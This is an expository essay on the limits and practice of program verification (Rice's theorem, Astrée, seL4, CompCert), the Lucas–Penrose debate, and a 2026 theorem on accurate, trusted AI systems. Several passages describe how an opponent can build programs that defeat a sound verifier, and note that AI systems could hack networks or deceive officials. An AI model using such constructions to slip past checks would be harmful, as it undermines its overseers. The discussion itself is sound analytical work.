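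Suppose we accept a checker only if Peano arithmetic proves that every program it approves runs for ever. Let p be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic and stops if it finds one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, p runs for ever, but no accepted checker can approve it. If one did, Peano arithmetic could prove that the checker approves p, by retracing the calculation, and so prove that p runs for ever. Peano arithmetic would then prove its own consistency, which the second incompleteness theorem rules out. A checker that approves p and answers "don't know" about everything else never makes a mistake, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this.

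Whether we can prove that p never stops depends on the standard of proof. Gentzen's consistency proof shows that it never stops, for anyone who accepts the proof's extra assumption. To show that no method can verify p, a sceptic would have to show that every reasonable standard fails on p. Gödel's construction does not show this, because it produces a new program for each standard. Verifying a program still requires an argument about that particular program, and no procedure is guaranteed to find one.

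### Three test programs

If a program's only line returns 0 whatever the input, reading that line is enough to prove that the program halts and never outputs a password. A reply in the online discussion *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much from studying AI source* uses this example to dispute the title's claim.

The proof is easy because of how the program is written, not because of what it does. Another program might check whether its input codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic, returning 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this program also returns 0 on every input, but Peano arithmetic cannot prove this because the statement is equivalent to Con(PA). Rice's theorem covers every program with a given behaviour, including contrived ones like this, but an engineer needs only one and can choose one that is easy to verify.

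Goldbach's conjecture is a harder test. A program can go through 4, 6, 8 and so on, try all pairs of primes for each, and halt if it reaches a number that no pair adds up to. It halts only if the conjecture is false, so running it will find a counterexample if one exists but can never show that none does. The Alignment Forum's *Rice's theorem* describes the same asymmetry in asking whether a function returns a value for at least one input.

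One of the two constant checkers is right about the Goldbach program, but nobody knows which. The program may still be verifiable, because mathematicians have neither proved the conjecture nor shown that it lacks a proof, even in Peano arithmetic. Anyone can already prove other things about the program from its text, such as that it never opens a file or sends a message. If the program needs to stop, the simplest remedy is to add a counter that ends the run after a million steps. The modified program is certain to halt, even though the conjecture remains open.

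The remaining test is a program that comes with a proof of its own correctness. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes one version, proof-carrying code. A compiler outputs machine code together with a proof that the code meets a specification, such as never accessing memory it should not. The recipient runs a small checker on the proof and does not have to trust the compiler or its author. Whether code is memory-safe is undecidable in general, but the checker only has to determine whether a given proof is valid, which a program can always do.

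Somebody still has to find the proof. No automatic method can find one for every memory-safe program, because combining such a method with a search for violations would decide memory safety, which is undecidable. But someone who writes the program and the proof together can design the program so that it can be proved safe. The programming language of the proof assistant Coq, for example, accepts only programs that pass a test guaranteeing that they halt. The test also rejects some programs that do halt.

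The self-published site *Bounded Systems Theory* summarizes this moderate view as "Incomplete — not impossible", but it adds no theorem to the classical ones.

### Verifiers that can answer "don't know"

Coq's test is a sound but incomplete verifier, meaning that its approvals are always right but it sometimes returns "don't know". Soundness alone is of little use, because a tool that always returns "don't know" is sound. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejects every program likewise counts as verified, although it is useless. A verifier's value depends on how often it can approve the programs people care about.

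In 1949, thirteen years after his paper on halting, Turing described a way to prove that a program halts. The idea is to find a whole number, computed from the program's variables, that gets smaller at every step and never falls below zero. This number cannot shrink forever, so the program must stop. For example, a loop might run as long as x and y are both above zero, and on each pass either lower x by 1 and raise y by 1, or just lower y by 1. Either way, 2x + y falls by 1, so the loop ends.

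Checking such a quantity is usually easy, but finding one is hard, and sometimes none exists. Suppose the first branch lowers x by 1 and sets y to whatever number a user types in. No whole number fixed in advance can count down the remaining passes, because the user can always type a larger number.

Newer termination provers avoid this problem by using several quantities at once. In the example, they show that between any two passes, however far apart, either x or y has gone down. If the first branch has run in between, x is lower, and otherwise y is. By Ramsey's theorem, an endless run would then contain an endless series of passes along which the same variable fell every time, which is impossible for a positive whole number. Comparing only neighbouring passes would not be enough. Suppose a loop alternates between lowering x while resetting y and lowering y while resetting x. One of the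 variables falls on every pass, yet the loop can run for ever.

Some of these tools start with a set of candidate quantities, search for a part of the run in which none of them decreases, and use that part to find another quantity. They typically cannot analyse the multiplication of two variables, so they treat the result as if it could be any number. A proof that works for any number also works for the true product, so the tool is still correct when it reports that a program halts. However, it may return "don't know" for a program that does halt. By 2011, termination provers could handle Windows device drivers and other simple systems code of up to about 30,000 lines.

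Abstract interpretation applies the same kind of overestimate to every variable. Suppose x lies between 1 and 10, and an analyser records only each variable's range. It can approve a division by x, since the range does not include 0. If the program then sets y to x − x, the analyser subtracts one range from the other and concludes y lies between −9 and 9, although y is always 0. A division by y + 1 will therefore raise a false alarm. Cousot (2007) explains that this approach misses no run-time error, such as a division by zero, but that people have to investigate the false alarms by hand, which takes a great deal of work. The remedy is to choose approximations suited to one family of programs.

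Cousot's example is Astrée, an analyser that specialises in control software. According to its developers, in 2003 Astrée automatically proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, a program of 132,000 lines of C, contained no run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on an ordinary PC. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas give Airbus's view as a user that even a small number of false alarms must be reduced to zero. A proof from Astrée rules out run-time errors but does not show that the software flies the aircraft correctly.

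The yearly competition SV-COMP measures what automatic verifiers can do. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026) describes a round with 61 verifiers for C and 36,402 tasks, covering six properties that include termination and memory safety. The winning score was 83 per cent of the available points for detecting or excluding arithmetic overflow, 73 per cent for memory safety, and 55 per cent for tasks asking whether a program can ever reach a given function (SV-COMP, 2026). These percentages differ from the share of tasks solved, because a proof of correctness earns more points than finding a bug and wrong answers lose points. Still, they show that even the best tools leave much undone. Tools also give wrong answers, so users cannot assume that a tool is sound.

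### Two large verified programs

Automatic tools mostly check for particular kinds of error. People can use a proof assistant to prove that a program meets a full specification, if they are willing to write the proof.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, verified its C code in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. They wrote an abstract specification of what each call to the kernel should do, followed by a detailed version that includes the data structures and algorithms. They then proved that the detailed version does only what the abstract one allows, and that the C code does only what the detailed version allows. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives the verified part as 7,500 lines of C, which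 leaves out the assembly and the code that starts the system.

The proof has about 200,000 lines. It took some 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4 and the rest on research and general tools. Designing and programming the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues showed that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it finishes, even if a malicious program chooses the arguments. They had therefore answered the halting question for every possible call to this program. Earlier testing and use had found 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. Most were simple slips, but many could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

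The 2009 proof of seL4 assumed that the compiler, assembly code, start-up code, cache management and hardware were correct. Klein, Andronick and colleagues extended the proof to the binary code in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, so some configurations no longer depend on trusting the compiler. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists the assembly code, start-up code and hardware as assumptions, and says the proofs don't cover secrets leaked through the timing of operations. It also lists the consistency of higher-order logic, which Isabelle/HOL uses. This is the only assumption that Gödel's second theorem prevents the logic from proving itself, but the project considers faults in the hardware and low-level code much more likely to cause trouble.

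The seL4 project reports no failure of verified code to meet its specification in more than 15 years, but it has found defects in every class of unverified code. No proof about the code can rule out that the specification fails to describe what users want. Changing verified code also takes a lot of work. One new feature that affected less than 5 per cent of the code took about a person-year to re-verify.

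CompCert, which Leroy developed with Coq, is a compiler from a large subset of C to PowerPC assembly language. Its proof shows that if a source program never does anything undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, the compiled program behaves as the source prescribes. The 2009 version took about 3 person-years and had 42,000 lines of Coq, of which 14 per cent defined the compiler and 76 per cent proved it correct. The Hasp Project's *Formal Verification of Compilers* gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018.

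Leroy lists what users of CompCert still have to trust:

- the formal descriptions of C and of the assembly language;
- the unverified parser, assembler and linker;
- the software that turns the Coq text into a running compiler;
- Coq itself, including the consistency of its logic.

The seL4 project quotes an independent test in which researchers compiled randomly generated programs with many C compilers. CompCert's development version of early 2011 was the only one in which they found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. No general method can decide whether two programs behave alike, but Leroy needed only a proof about one compiler. For some steps, he used unverified code and added a checker that rejects any result it cannot confirm.

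### When the sceptic is right

seL4 and the core of CompCert each have fewer than 10,000 lines of code, which people wrote with verification in mind. A sceptic can accept these successes and still be right about a different system, if the cases that get "don't know" are the ones that matter. The French research agency ANR gives an example. AstréeA, a successor to Astrée, was built for avionics software in which many processes run at once. After four years of work, it could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, "albeit with many alarms". Every alarm is a place where the software might be faulty and where someone has to look. Even on a program of a few hundred thousand lines, false alarms at a rate of 5 per cent would take several person-years to clear. A tool's high success rate on other programs is no help to people who need an approval for this one.

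The sceptic is also in a stronger position when an opponent chooses the program. Suppose V is a sound verifier for the property "never outputs the password" and always returns an answer. An opponent with a copy of V can write a program that runs V on the program's own text, outputs the password if V approves, and otherwise does nothing. V cannot approve this program, because the program would then output the password. V therefore returns "don't know", and the program does nothing. The program is harmless, as anyone who knows that V is sound can see, but V has failed to approve it. A cruder trick is to write a program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and outputs the password if it finds one. Nobody could approve that program without proving the conjecture.

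What the opponent gains depends on what people do when the verifier answers "don't know". If they run only approved programs, the opponent can only get a program rejected. If they run every program in which the verifier finds no fault, the opponent can get a harmful one run. Running only approved programs is the safe policy, but it blocks every useful program that the verifier cannot approve.

An opponent who can choose only the inputs has much less power. The seL4 proof covers every call a program can make to the kernel, so no call can do anything the specification does not allow. The opponent has to exploit something outside the proof, such as the hardware, the timing of operations or a requirement missing from the specification.

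## The argument that no machine can match a human mathematician

A person who knows that the verifier V is sound can see that the opponent's program is harmless, although V cannot approve it. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the same pattern against mechanism, the view that the human mind is a machine:

1. A machine has a finite set of rules and starting assumptions, so the arithmetical statements it can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system.
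2. If that system is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G, which the machine cannot produce as true.
3. A human mathematician can see that G is true.
4. The human can therefore do something that this machine cannot, so the human mind is not this machine.
5. The same reasoning works against any other machine, so mechanism is false.

If the argument succeeds, it refutes strong artificial intelligence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* defines as the view that people could in principle build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. The theorem about accurate and trusted systems in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) also draws on Gödel, but it does not aim to show that such a machine is impossible.

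Lucas anticipated attempts to repair the machine. Adding G as an axiom, or even adding a routine that adds one Gödel sentence after another, only produces a new machine with a Gödel sentence of its own. Random choices do not help either, because a consistent machine can choose at random only between steps that its rules allow.

Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person who wins in this way beats only one machine, and that nobody can beat all machines at once. Lucas replied that he did not need to, because mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything a mind can. He therefore lets the mechanist name any machine and then points to something it cannot do. He claims only that minds and machines differ. He grants that machines are superior in some respects and that the question they fail on is trivial.

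### Seeing that the Gödel sentence is true

Hilary Putnam objected to premise 3. A mathematician can prove "if T is consistent, then G", but T can prove that too, as step 3 in the proof of the second incompleteness theorem shows. To assert G itself, the mathematician has to know that T is consistent.

For some systems, consistency is very hard to establish. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, considers a machine whose axioms are those of Peano arithmetic plus the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture that bears on the distribution of prime numbers. Georg Kreisel showed that the hypothesis can be stated as a claim that every number has a certain checkable property. If the hypothesis is false, Peano arithmetic can confirm a counterexample by calculation, so the machine is inconsistent. If it is true, all the machine's axioms are true, so the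 machine is consistent. Nobody can therefore see that this machine's Gödel sentence is true without settling the Riemann hypothesis.

Lucas could say that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time would be able to tell whether any given system is consistent. But such a mathematician could also settle every statement of the form "every number has this checkable property", which no program can do. As Koellner points out, crediting the mind with this power at the start assumes the conclusion.

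In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospect he first read at a conference in 1990, Lucas (2003) answered that the mechanist has to supply the missing knowledge. In his view, anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be able to say whether it would assert its own Gödel sentence, and should find out if they don't know. If the machine would assert it, the machine is inconsistent and will assert anything, unlike a mind. If it would not, there is something it does not prove, so it is consistent and the human can conclude that the sentence is true.

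This makes the contest unequal, because the human now has information that the machine lacks. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, notes that a system F can learn from an outside source that F is consistent, and infer its Gödel sentence, without contradiction. Gödel's theorem rules out only that F reaches this conclusion using only its own axioms and rules. Lucas might object that a machine with an extra premise is a different machine, but he does not count the human, who was also given an extra premise, as a different mind.

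Artemov objects that if Peano arithmetic can verify its own consistency through a selector proof, then machines can verify theirs too, and human minds have no advantage on this point. This makes the machine's failure look less important, but it does not refute premise 2. Peano arithmetic still does not prove the sentence Con(PA), and Lucas's argument needs only one sentence that the machine cannot prove.

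### A machine that does not know which machine it is

Suppose a person is a machine whose theorems are those of a consistent system F. By the second incompleteness theorem, that person cannot prove that F is consistent. This is surprising only if we expect people to recognise F as sound when they see it, but F might be as complicated as the brain. In *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), Benacerraf therefore left open the possibility that people are machines but cannot find out which machines they are.

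Lucas calls this version of mechanism vacuous. He asks why anyone should believe that a black box contains a machine if no one is allowed to look inside. The complaint is fair if the mechanist offers no other evidence. But "some machine produces exactly these theorems" is either true or false, even if no one can name the machine. Neuroscience and building AI systems can also provide evidence for it, and premises 1 to 4 do not refute it.

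Roger Penrose tried to close this gap in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that mathematicians do not use any algorithm that they could know to be sound. Chalmers accepts this much, because it allows that they may use a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is. Penrose considered that possibility far-fetched. He argued that if someone showed us F, we would recognise its axioms as true and its rules as valid, and would therefore know that F is sound. His reason was that we could hardly be relying on rules that we find dubious.

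Chalmers objects that F could be a simulation of a whole brain, or a neural network that takes in a statement and eventually outputs "yes" or "no", rather than a textbook system. Logicians can convert any such program into axioms and rules with the same theorems, but a single "rule" may be as complicated as the original program, so nobody could judge its validity by inspection.

Penrose (1996) replied that it is hard to see where such an algorithm could have come from. It would have to deal correctly with mathematics beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and skill in that mathematics did not help our ancestors survive. He thinks it more plausible that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. He admits that the algorithm is logically possible but thinks it improbable, so at this point the case against mechanism no longer rests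 on Gödel's theorem.

### Gödel's disjunction

In 1951, Gödel himself drew the weaker conclusion that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are mathematical problems that no human proof can settle, or both.

Suppose that some machine proves exactly the statements that an idealised human mind could prove, and that all of them are true. By the first incompleteness theorem, there is a true arithmetical sentence that the machine does not prove. It does not prove the negation either, because the negation is false, so the human mind cannot settle that sentence. Therefore, either the mind surpasses every machine or there are arithmetical problems it cannot solve. Gödel called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact". He believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is beyond it, but he did not think he could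 prove either claim.

Koellner checks these claims in a formal system called EAT, which adds to Peano arithmetic a notion of truth and a notion of what the idealised mind can prove. The axioms are generous to Lucas. They state that the idealised mind can prove every truth of pure logic, that it can draw every consequence of what it proves, that whatever it proves is true, and that when it can prove something it can also prove that it can. William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson had established what follows:

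| Claim | Status in EAT |
|---|---|
| Gödel's disjunction | Provable (Reinhardt) |
| Some machine proves exactly what the idealised mind can prove | Not refutable (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind can know that it is equivalent to some machine | Not refutable (Carlson) |
| There is a particular machine to which the idealised mind can know that it is equivalent | Refutable (Reinhardt) |

Koellner suspects that Lucas and Penrose confused the claims in the last two rows. Someone can know that one of a thousand lottery tickets will win without knowing which one. In the same way, the idealised mind could know that it is a machine without knowing which machine it is.

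EAT appears to contain every assumption that Lucas and Penrose made explicit in their original arguments. If so, those assumptions cannot refute mechanism, and anyone defending the arguments has to add a new one. The results also have little bearing on real mathematicians. Most truths of pure logic have more symbols than the observable universe has particles, and Koellner ends up doubting whether it makes sense to idealise the mind this far.

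### Knowing that one's own reasoning is sound

The new assumption in *Shadows of the Mind* is that we know our own reasoning to be sound. In the simplified form that Chalmers and Penrose discuss, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. In short, "I am F".
2. I know that my reasoning is sound. So if I am F, then F is sound, and so is F′, the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom.
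3. If F′ is sound, its Gödel sentence is true.
4. F′ cannot prove its own Gödel sentence.
5. But I have just derived that sentence from the assumption "I am F", and whatever I can derive from that assumption, F′ can prove.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

This argument does not require the mathematician to inspect F or know that "I am F" is true, so Putnam's and Benacerraf's objections do not apply. Chalmers considers it much better than Lucas's.

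He locates the error in the claim to know one's own soundness, which leads to a contradiction even without assuming that the reasoner is a machine. His proof, which Daryl McCullough suggested to him, adapts Löb's work. He considers a reasoner who knows basic arithmetic, and replaces "T proves A" in Löb's three conditions with "I believe A", where belief means complete certainty. Under these conditions, the reasoner notices when it believes something, knows that it notices, and knows that it draws the obvious consequences of its beliefs. By the substitution trick, there is a sentence that amounts to "I do not believe this sentence". The reasoner can work out that believing this sentence would make its beliefs contradictory. If it is certain that its beliefs are consistent, it concludes that it does not believe the sentence. But that conclusion is what the sentence states, so the reasoner believes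 the sentence, and its beliefs are contradictory.

Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner is allowed to hold beliefs about anything. He had restricted his argument to statements that a particular program never halts. According to Penrose, a reasoner that asserts such a statement exactly when it is true can trust its own soundness, because "I do not believe this sentence" is not a statement of the permitted kind, and the reasoner never has to assert it.

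This works for Penrose's imaginary reasoner, which no program could imitate. If the reasoner is a program, however, "I never assert this sentence" means that a program searching the reasoner's assertions for that sentence never halts, and the contradiction returns. Penrose would conclude that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness cannot be a program. A mechanist can accept that but deny that people have any right to such certainty. Mathematicians do trust their methods, but Lucas himself says that one can know something and still allow that one might conceivably be wrong, and a machine can have that kind of trust too.

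Logicians have since tried to formalise Penrose's argument, which requires a notion of truth that applies to sentences about truth. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, shows that in a system called DTK, Gödel's disjunction is provable, Penrose's argument is invalid, and neither half of the disjunction can be proved or refuted. *Analysis of Penrose’s Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* defends the two steps that Koellner rejects, but finds the argument partly inconclusive. *A Note on Gödel’s First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* derives a restricted version of Penrose's conclusion under certain conditions. But *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* finds that no consistent theory allows a straightforward formalisation, and that the one version that works depends on a pathological feature of the theory. Penrose's conclusion could still be true,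 but the arguments for it so far depend on disputed rules for reasoning about truth.

### Reasoners that make mistakes

The incompleteness theorems apply only to consistent systems, and people make mistakes. Turing pointed out in a 1947 lecture that the theorems set no limit on the intelligence of a machine that does not claim to be infallible. Putnam later suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines.

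Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, but people reject many statements and, when they notice a contradiction, withdraw one side of it. He compared human errors to the occasional malfunction of a machine whose rules are consistent, and argued that a self-correcting machine would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. Penrose likewise says his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle, after they have corrected their errors.

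But the theorem does not always apply to a machine that corrects itself. Suppose a machine starts from Peano arithmetic and goes through all arithmetical sentences in a fixed order. It accepts each one provisionally, and switches to the negation if it ever finds that the sentence contradicts Peano arithmetic together with its verdicts on earlier sentences. It changes its verdict on each sentence only finitely many times. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, its final verdicts form a consistent and complete theory. Gödel's theorem allows this because no program can list exactly the final verdicts. A program can list everything the machine ever accepts, but that list includes statements it later withdraws.

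Lucas discussed a proposal of this sort by the logician Hartley Rogers and insisted that Gödel's method would work on any machine that follows rules. He was wrong about that, but he also made the better point that such a machine may accept the negation of a Gödel sentence and never discover the error. A machine that aims for completeness in this way risks accepting falsehoods, as do people who extend mathematics by trial and error.

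Chalmers does not rely on human error in his reply to Penrose. He thinks doing so would concede that a machine must be unsound to match human arithmetic, which he finds implausible.

### What AI mathematics can and cannot settle

A looser version of the argument predicts that computers will handle routine calculation but fail at mathematics that requires insight. The results of AI systems count against this prediction. FrontierMath is a collection of problems that the research organisation Epoch AI obtained from mathematicians, with research-level problems in Tier 4. The best AI score on Tier 4 was very low when the tier launched in 2025, but rose severalfold within a year.

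These results count against Penrose's claim that mathematical ability is unlikely to arise in an algorithm that nobody can recognise as sound. Engineers trained these systems without writing down axioms for them, and nobody can tell from their parameters whether their reasoning is sound. However, FrontierMath problems have answers that a program can check, so a high score is weaker evidence of ability in other mathematical work, such as choosing which questions to ask.

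However, no test score can settle the logical argument. Lucas wrote that a machine might outdo a human mind in nearly all respects and still fail on its own Gödel sentence, which no benchmark contains. A machine that works in set theory can even prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, a different system. Failure on every FrontierMath problem would not have supported Lucas either, because Gödel's theorem gives no reason to expect it. A machine could also reproduce any finite list of answers from a stored table. Lucas accepted this when critics pointed out that a program could replay everything a dead person had ever said. His claim is about what a mind could go on to do without limit.

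### Why the argument would not make AI safe

Some people argue that because no machine can have true intelligence, no machine can cause a catastrophe. This argument assumes that only a system with every human ability can do catastrophic harm. Gödel's theorem does not support that assumption, and neither does Lucas. He held that people could build a machine to simulate any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, but not one machine that simulates all of it. Breaking into a computer network, designing a pathogen and deceiving an official are all particular pieces of behaviour, and none of them requires proving a Gödel sentence.

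Lucas also allowed that a sufficiently complicated construction of valves and relays might stop behaving like a machine, answer the Gödel question correctly and have a mind of its own. By his definition it would no longer be a machine, but reclassifying it would not reduce any danger it posed to people.

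## The theorem that an accurate, trusted system falls short of human reasoning

Lucas compared the human mind with every possible machine. Rina Panigrahy of Google Research and Vatsal Sharan of the University of Southern California make a narrower claim in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, which they presented at the Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing in 2026. Their theorem covers only AI systems that never make a false claim and that people assume never make one. For every such system, there is a problem that it cannot solve but that those people can easily solve with a proof.

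The proof closely follows Gödel's and Turing's, but its treatment of trust is new. The paper defines trust as an assumption people make about a system, whether or not the system deserves it.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan define an AI system as anything that takes an instance of a task, such as a program to check, and either answers or abstains, for example by returning "don't know". It may make random choices and need not give a proof. They then define three properties:

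- A system is accurate if every answer it gives is correct. If it makes random choices, it must have no chance at all of giving a wrong answer.
- A system is trusted by a group of people if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, for every instance that a human can provably solve, it has some chance above zero of solving that instance too.

An accurate program checker is therefore a sound verifier. Accuracy is a property of the system and doesn't depend on whether people trust it. A system might be accurate even though no available test or proof can establish it, and people might trust an inaccurate system because their tests missed its errors. The theorem applies whether trust is based on proof, testing or both.

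In their September 2025 preprint, Panigrahy and Sharan used "safe" to mean "accurate" and "AGI" to mean "human-level reasoning", and concluded that safety, trust and AGI were incompatible. In the published version, they keep the argument but claim much less. A system that never says anything false can still do harm, for instance by giving correct instructions for making a weapon, and a system that sometimes errs may be harmless. They therefore link accuracy to safety only in some situations. They also acknowledge that their definitions leave out many aspects of AI safety and that there is no generally accepted definition of AGI. The theorem therefore does not show that a safe AGI is impossible.

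### A program that does the opposite

The main example is the task of deciding whether a program halts on every input. Suppose that a system A always returns an answer and makes no random choices. We can write a program Q that takes no input and works as follows:

1. Run A on the text of Q.
2. If A returns "halts", loop forever.
3. If A returns anything else, stop.

Q can refer to its own text by the same substitution trick that produced Gödel's sentence G.

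If A returns "halts", Q loops forever, so A is wrong. If A returns "does not halt", Q stops, so A is wrong again. An accurate A must therefore return "don't know", and Q then stops.

People who trust A can reach this conclusion without running anything. From their assumption that A is accurate, they can prove that A will not return "halts" and that Q will halt. Since A cannot return "halts" for Q, it does not have human-level reasoning by the paper's definition.

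For systems that make random choices or might run forever without returning an answer, Panigrahy and Sharan use a more elaborate program that never runs A. Its input is a program P together with a step-by-step record of a run of A on P. It first checks the record, and stops if the record is invalid or does not end with the verdict that P halts on every input. Otherwise it runs P on that same input and returns P's output with the word "Not" in front. Checking a finished record always ends, even if A sometimes runs forever. The argument also covers random choices, because if A has any chance of approving a program, there is a possible record of it doing so.

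If A is accurate, the elaborate program always halts, because it runs only programs that A has correctly approved. Suppose there were a record of A approving the elaborate program. If the program were given its own text and that record, it would have to return its own output with "Not" in front, which is impossible. So an accurate A cannot approve the elaborate program.

The paper states this last step for any A, but the step holds only if A is accurate. If A is inaccurate, the program may call itself forever and never return an output, in which case there is no contradiction and A's approval is wrong. The theorem still holds because it assumes that A is accurate.

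### Harmful programs, time limits and probabilities

Panigrahy and Sharan prove the same result for harmful behaviour, using a program like the earlier one that outputs a password only if the verifier approves it. They then extend the result to every semantic property that Rice's theorem covers, provided that running the checker does not itself give a program that property. For example, if a checker entered a harmful state every time it ran, any program that called it would be harmful.

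They also apply the theorem to planning, which means finding a series of moves from a starting state to a goal. Each stage in a program's run can serve as a state, each step as a move, and halting as the goal. A system that could always tell whether the goal is reachable could then tell whether the program halts. It follows that some planning problems have no solution, and there is a short proof of this if we trust the system, but the system can only return "don't know".

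A version with a time limit does not depend on undecidability, so the finiteness of real computers is no objection to it. In this version, the program runs A to determine whether the program itself halts within T steps. If A returns "does not halt in time", the program stops. Otherwise it loops forever.

Suppose that A returns "does not halt in time" after at most T − c steps, where c is the small, fixed number of steps the program needs to react. The program then halts within T steps, so A is wrong. "Halts in time" would also be wrong, because the program would then loop. An accurate A that uses at most T − c steps must therefore return "don't know". People who trust A can prove that the program does not halt in time. If it did, A would have returned "does not halt in time" and been wrong, but they trust that A is never wrong. This proof is equally short whether T is a thousand or a trillion.

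A can give the right answer if it has more time. It can simulate the program for T steps and then return "does not halt in time", which is correct because the program has used up its T steps waiting for A. The theorem therefore shows that A needs about T steps where people need a proof of constant length. The same difference applies to deciding whether one point in a finite network can be reached from another, if the network is described by a program that lists each point's neighbours. There is a similar gap for bounded consistency, since someone who assumes that a system is consistent can rule out contradictions of every length at once.

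A natural objection is that a system need only be right about as often as its answers suggest, not every time. Panigrahy and Sharan therefore replace accuracy with a form of calibration. If a system returns "halts" for a program with probability p above zero, the program must halt with a probability within 0.25 of p. The same rule applies to "does not halt". The programs may make random choices, so their chance of halting can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

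The program that defeats such a system runs A on its own text many times to estimate whether p, the probability that A returns "halts", is greater than 0.5. If the estimate is yes, the program loops forever, and if it is no, the program stops. The estimate is correct with probability at least 0.99 unless p is exactly 0.5, in which case the sampling may never end.

| Probability p that A returns "halts" | Probability that the program halts | What calibration requires |
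|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | At most 0.01 | More than 0.25 |
| Exactly 0.5 | At most 0.1 | At least 0.25 |
| Below 0.5 but above 0 | At least 0.99 | Less than 0.75 |
| 0 | At least 0.99 | Nothing |

A calibrated A can therefore never return "halts", although the program almost certainly halts. This shows that A never gives the right answer, but the paper's conclusion that A always abstains goes slightly beyond the proof. The definition's tolerance of 0.25 would still let A wrongly return "does not halt" up to about a quarter of the time.

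This form of calibration is stricter than the usual one. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the usual sense if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. This is an average over many days, so one bad forecast hardly affects it. The paper's definition applies to every program separately, and p is how often the system gives an answer, which may differ from any confidence it states. A system could therefore fail on this one program and still be well calibrated in the usual sense. How well calibrated current AI models are has to be measured.

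### What the human proof assumes

Nobody appears to have published a response to the theorem. Some objections carry over from the debate about Lucas and Penrose, and others follow from the paper's definitions.

Putnam's objection to Lucas applies here too. People who trust A prove only that if A is accurate, then Q halts, and A may be able to prove the same conditional statement. *Goedel's Incompleteness Theorem* (2021) likewise traces the human advantage in Lucas's argument to an assumption that an algorithm could also make.

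The elaborate version of the proof assumes nearly its whole conclusion. That program can fail to halt only if A has approved some program that loops, so assuming that it always halts comes close to assuming that A's approvals are correct. If people trust A because it passed many tests, their proof is only as reliable as those tests, whereas A is required to have no chance of error.

Assuming its own accuracy would not help A with Q, because Q loops as soon as A returns "halts". But a second system that assumes A is accurate can correctly return "halts", since Q runs only A. Q is therefore a problem for A in particular, not for machines in general.

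*A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (2025) raises a related objection to Penrose. It considers programs that sometimes fail to answer but are never wrong about whether another program halts when given its own code number. A person can outdo such a program only by knowing that it is never wrong, whereas the program receives only a number. The note proves that no program can recognise exactly which programs are reliable in this way. It argues that assuming people can do so begs the question, since the dispute is over whether people can do more than programs.

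Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this charge because they explicitly assume trust and do not claim that people can see that a system is accurate. But this means their theorem compares a system with people who have extra information about it. What people can prove also depends on what they assume, so under the paper's definition, a system might lose its human-level status when people start to trust it, even though the system has not changed.

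Proving what the simple program Q does requires no trust in A, because anyone can run A on Q and see the answer. If A returns "halts", Q loops, and if A returns anything else, Q stops. Either way, the observer can prove what Q does, while A has abstained or given the wrong answer. Every system that always returns an answer and makes no random choices therefore falls short of the paper's definition of human-level reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that a system can have at most two of the three properties, but giving up accuracy or trust would not make human-level reasoning possible for these systems. Trust matters when A might never return an answer, or when people want a result without waiting for A to finish.

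A system that answers every yes-or-no question by tossing a coin has a chance above zero of solving each one, so it counts as having human-level reasoning about whether programs halt. The definition requires so little that meeting it is no sign of skill. This weak requirement also makes the impossibility result stronger, since an accurate A has no chance of solving Q.

One way to repair A is to add the assumption that A is accurate. The resulting system, A′, can correctly report that Q halts. Panigrahy and Sharan correctly reply that the same construction then produces a new program that A′ cannot judge. Lucas gave a similar answer to people who wanted to add Gödel sentences to a machine. But people can judge the new program only by making a new assumption, that A′ is accurate, and another machine can make that assumption too. The theorem does not identify any stage at which people can continue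 and machines cannot.

### The same problem for people

Suppose someone asks you, "Will you answer no to this question?" If you say "yes", you are wrong because you did not answer no, and if you say "no", you are wrong because you did. If you never say anything false, you have to stay silent. A bystander who trusts you can work this out and correctly say that the answer is no.

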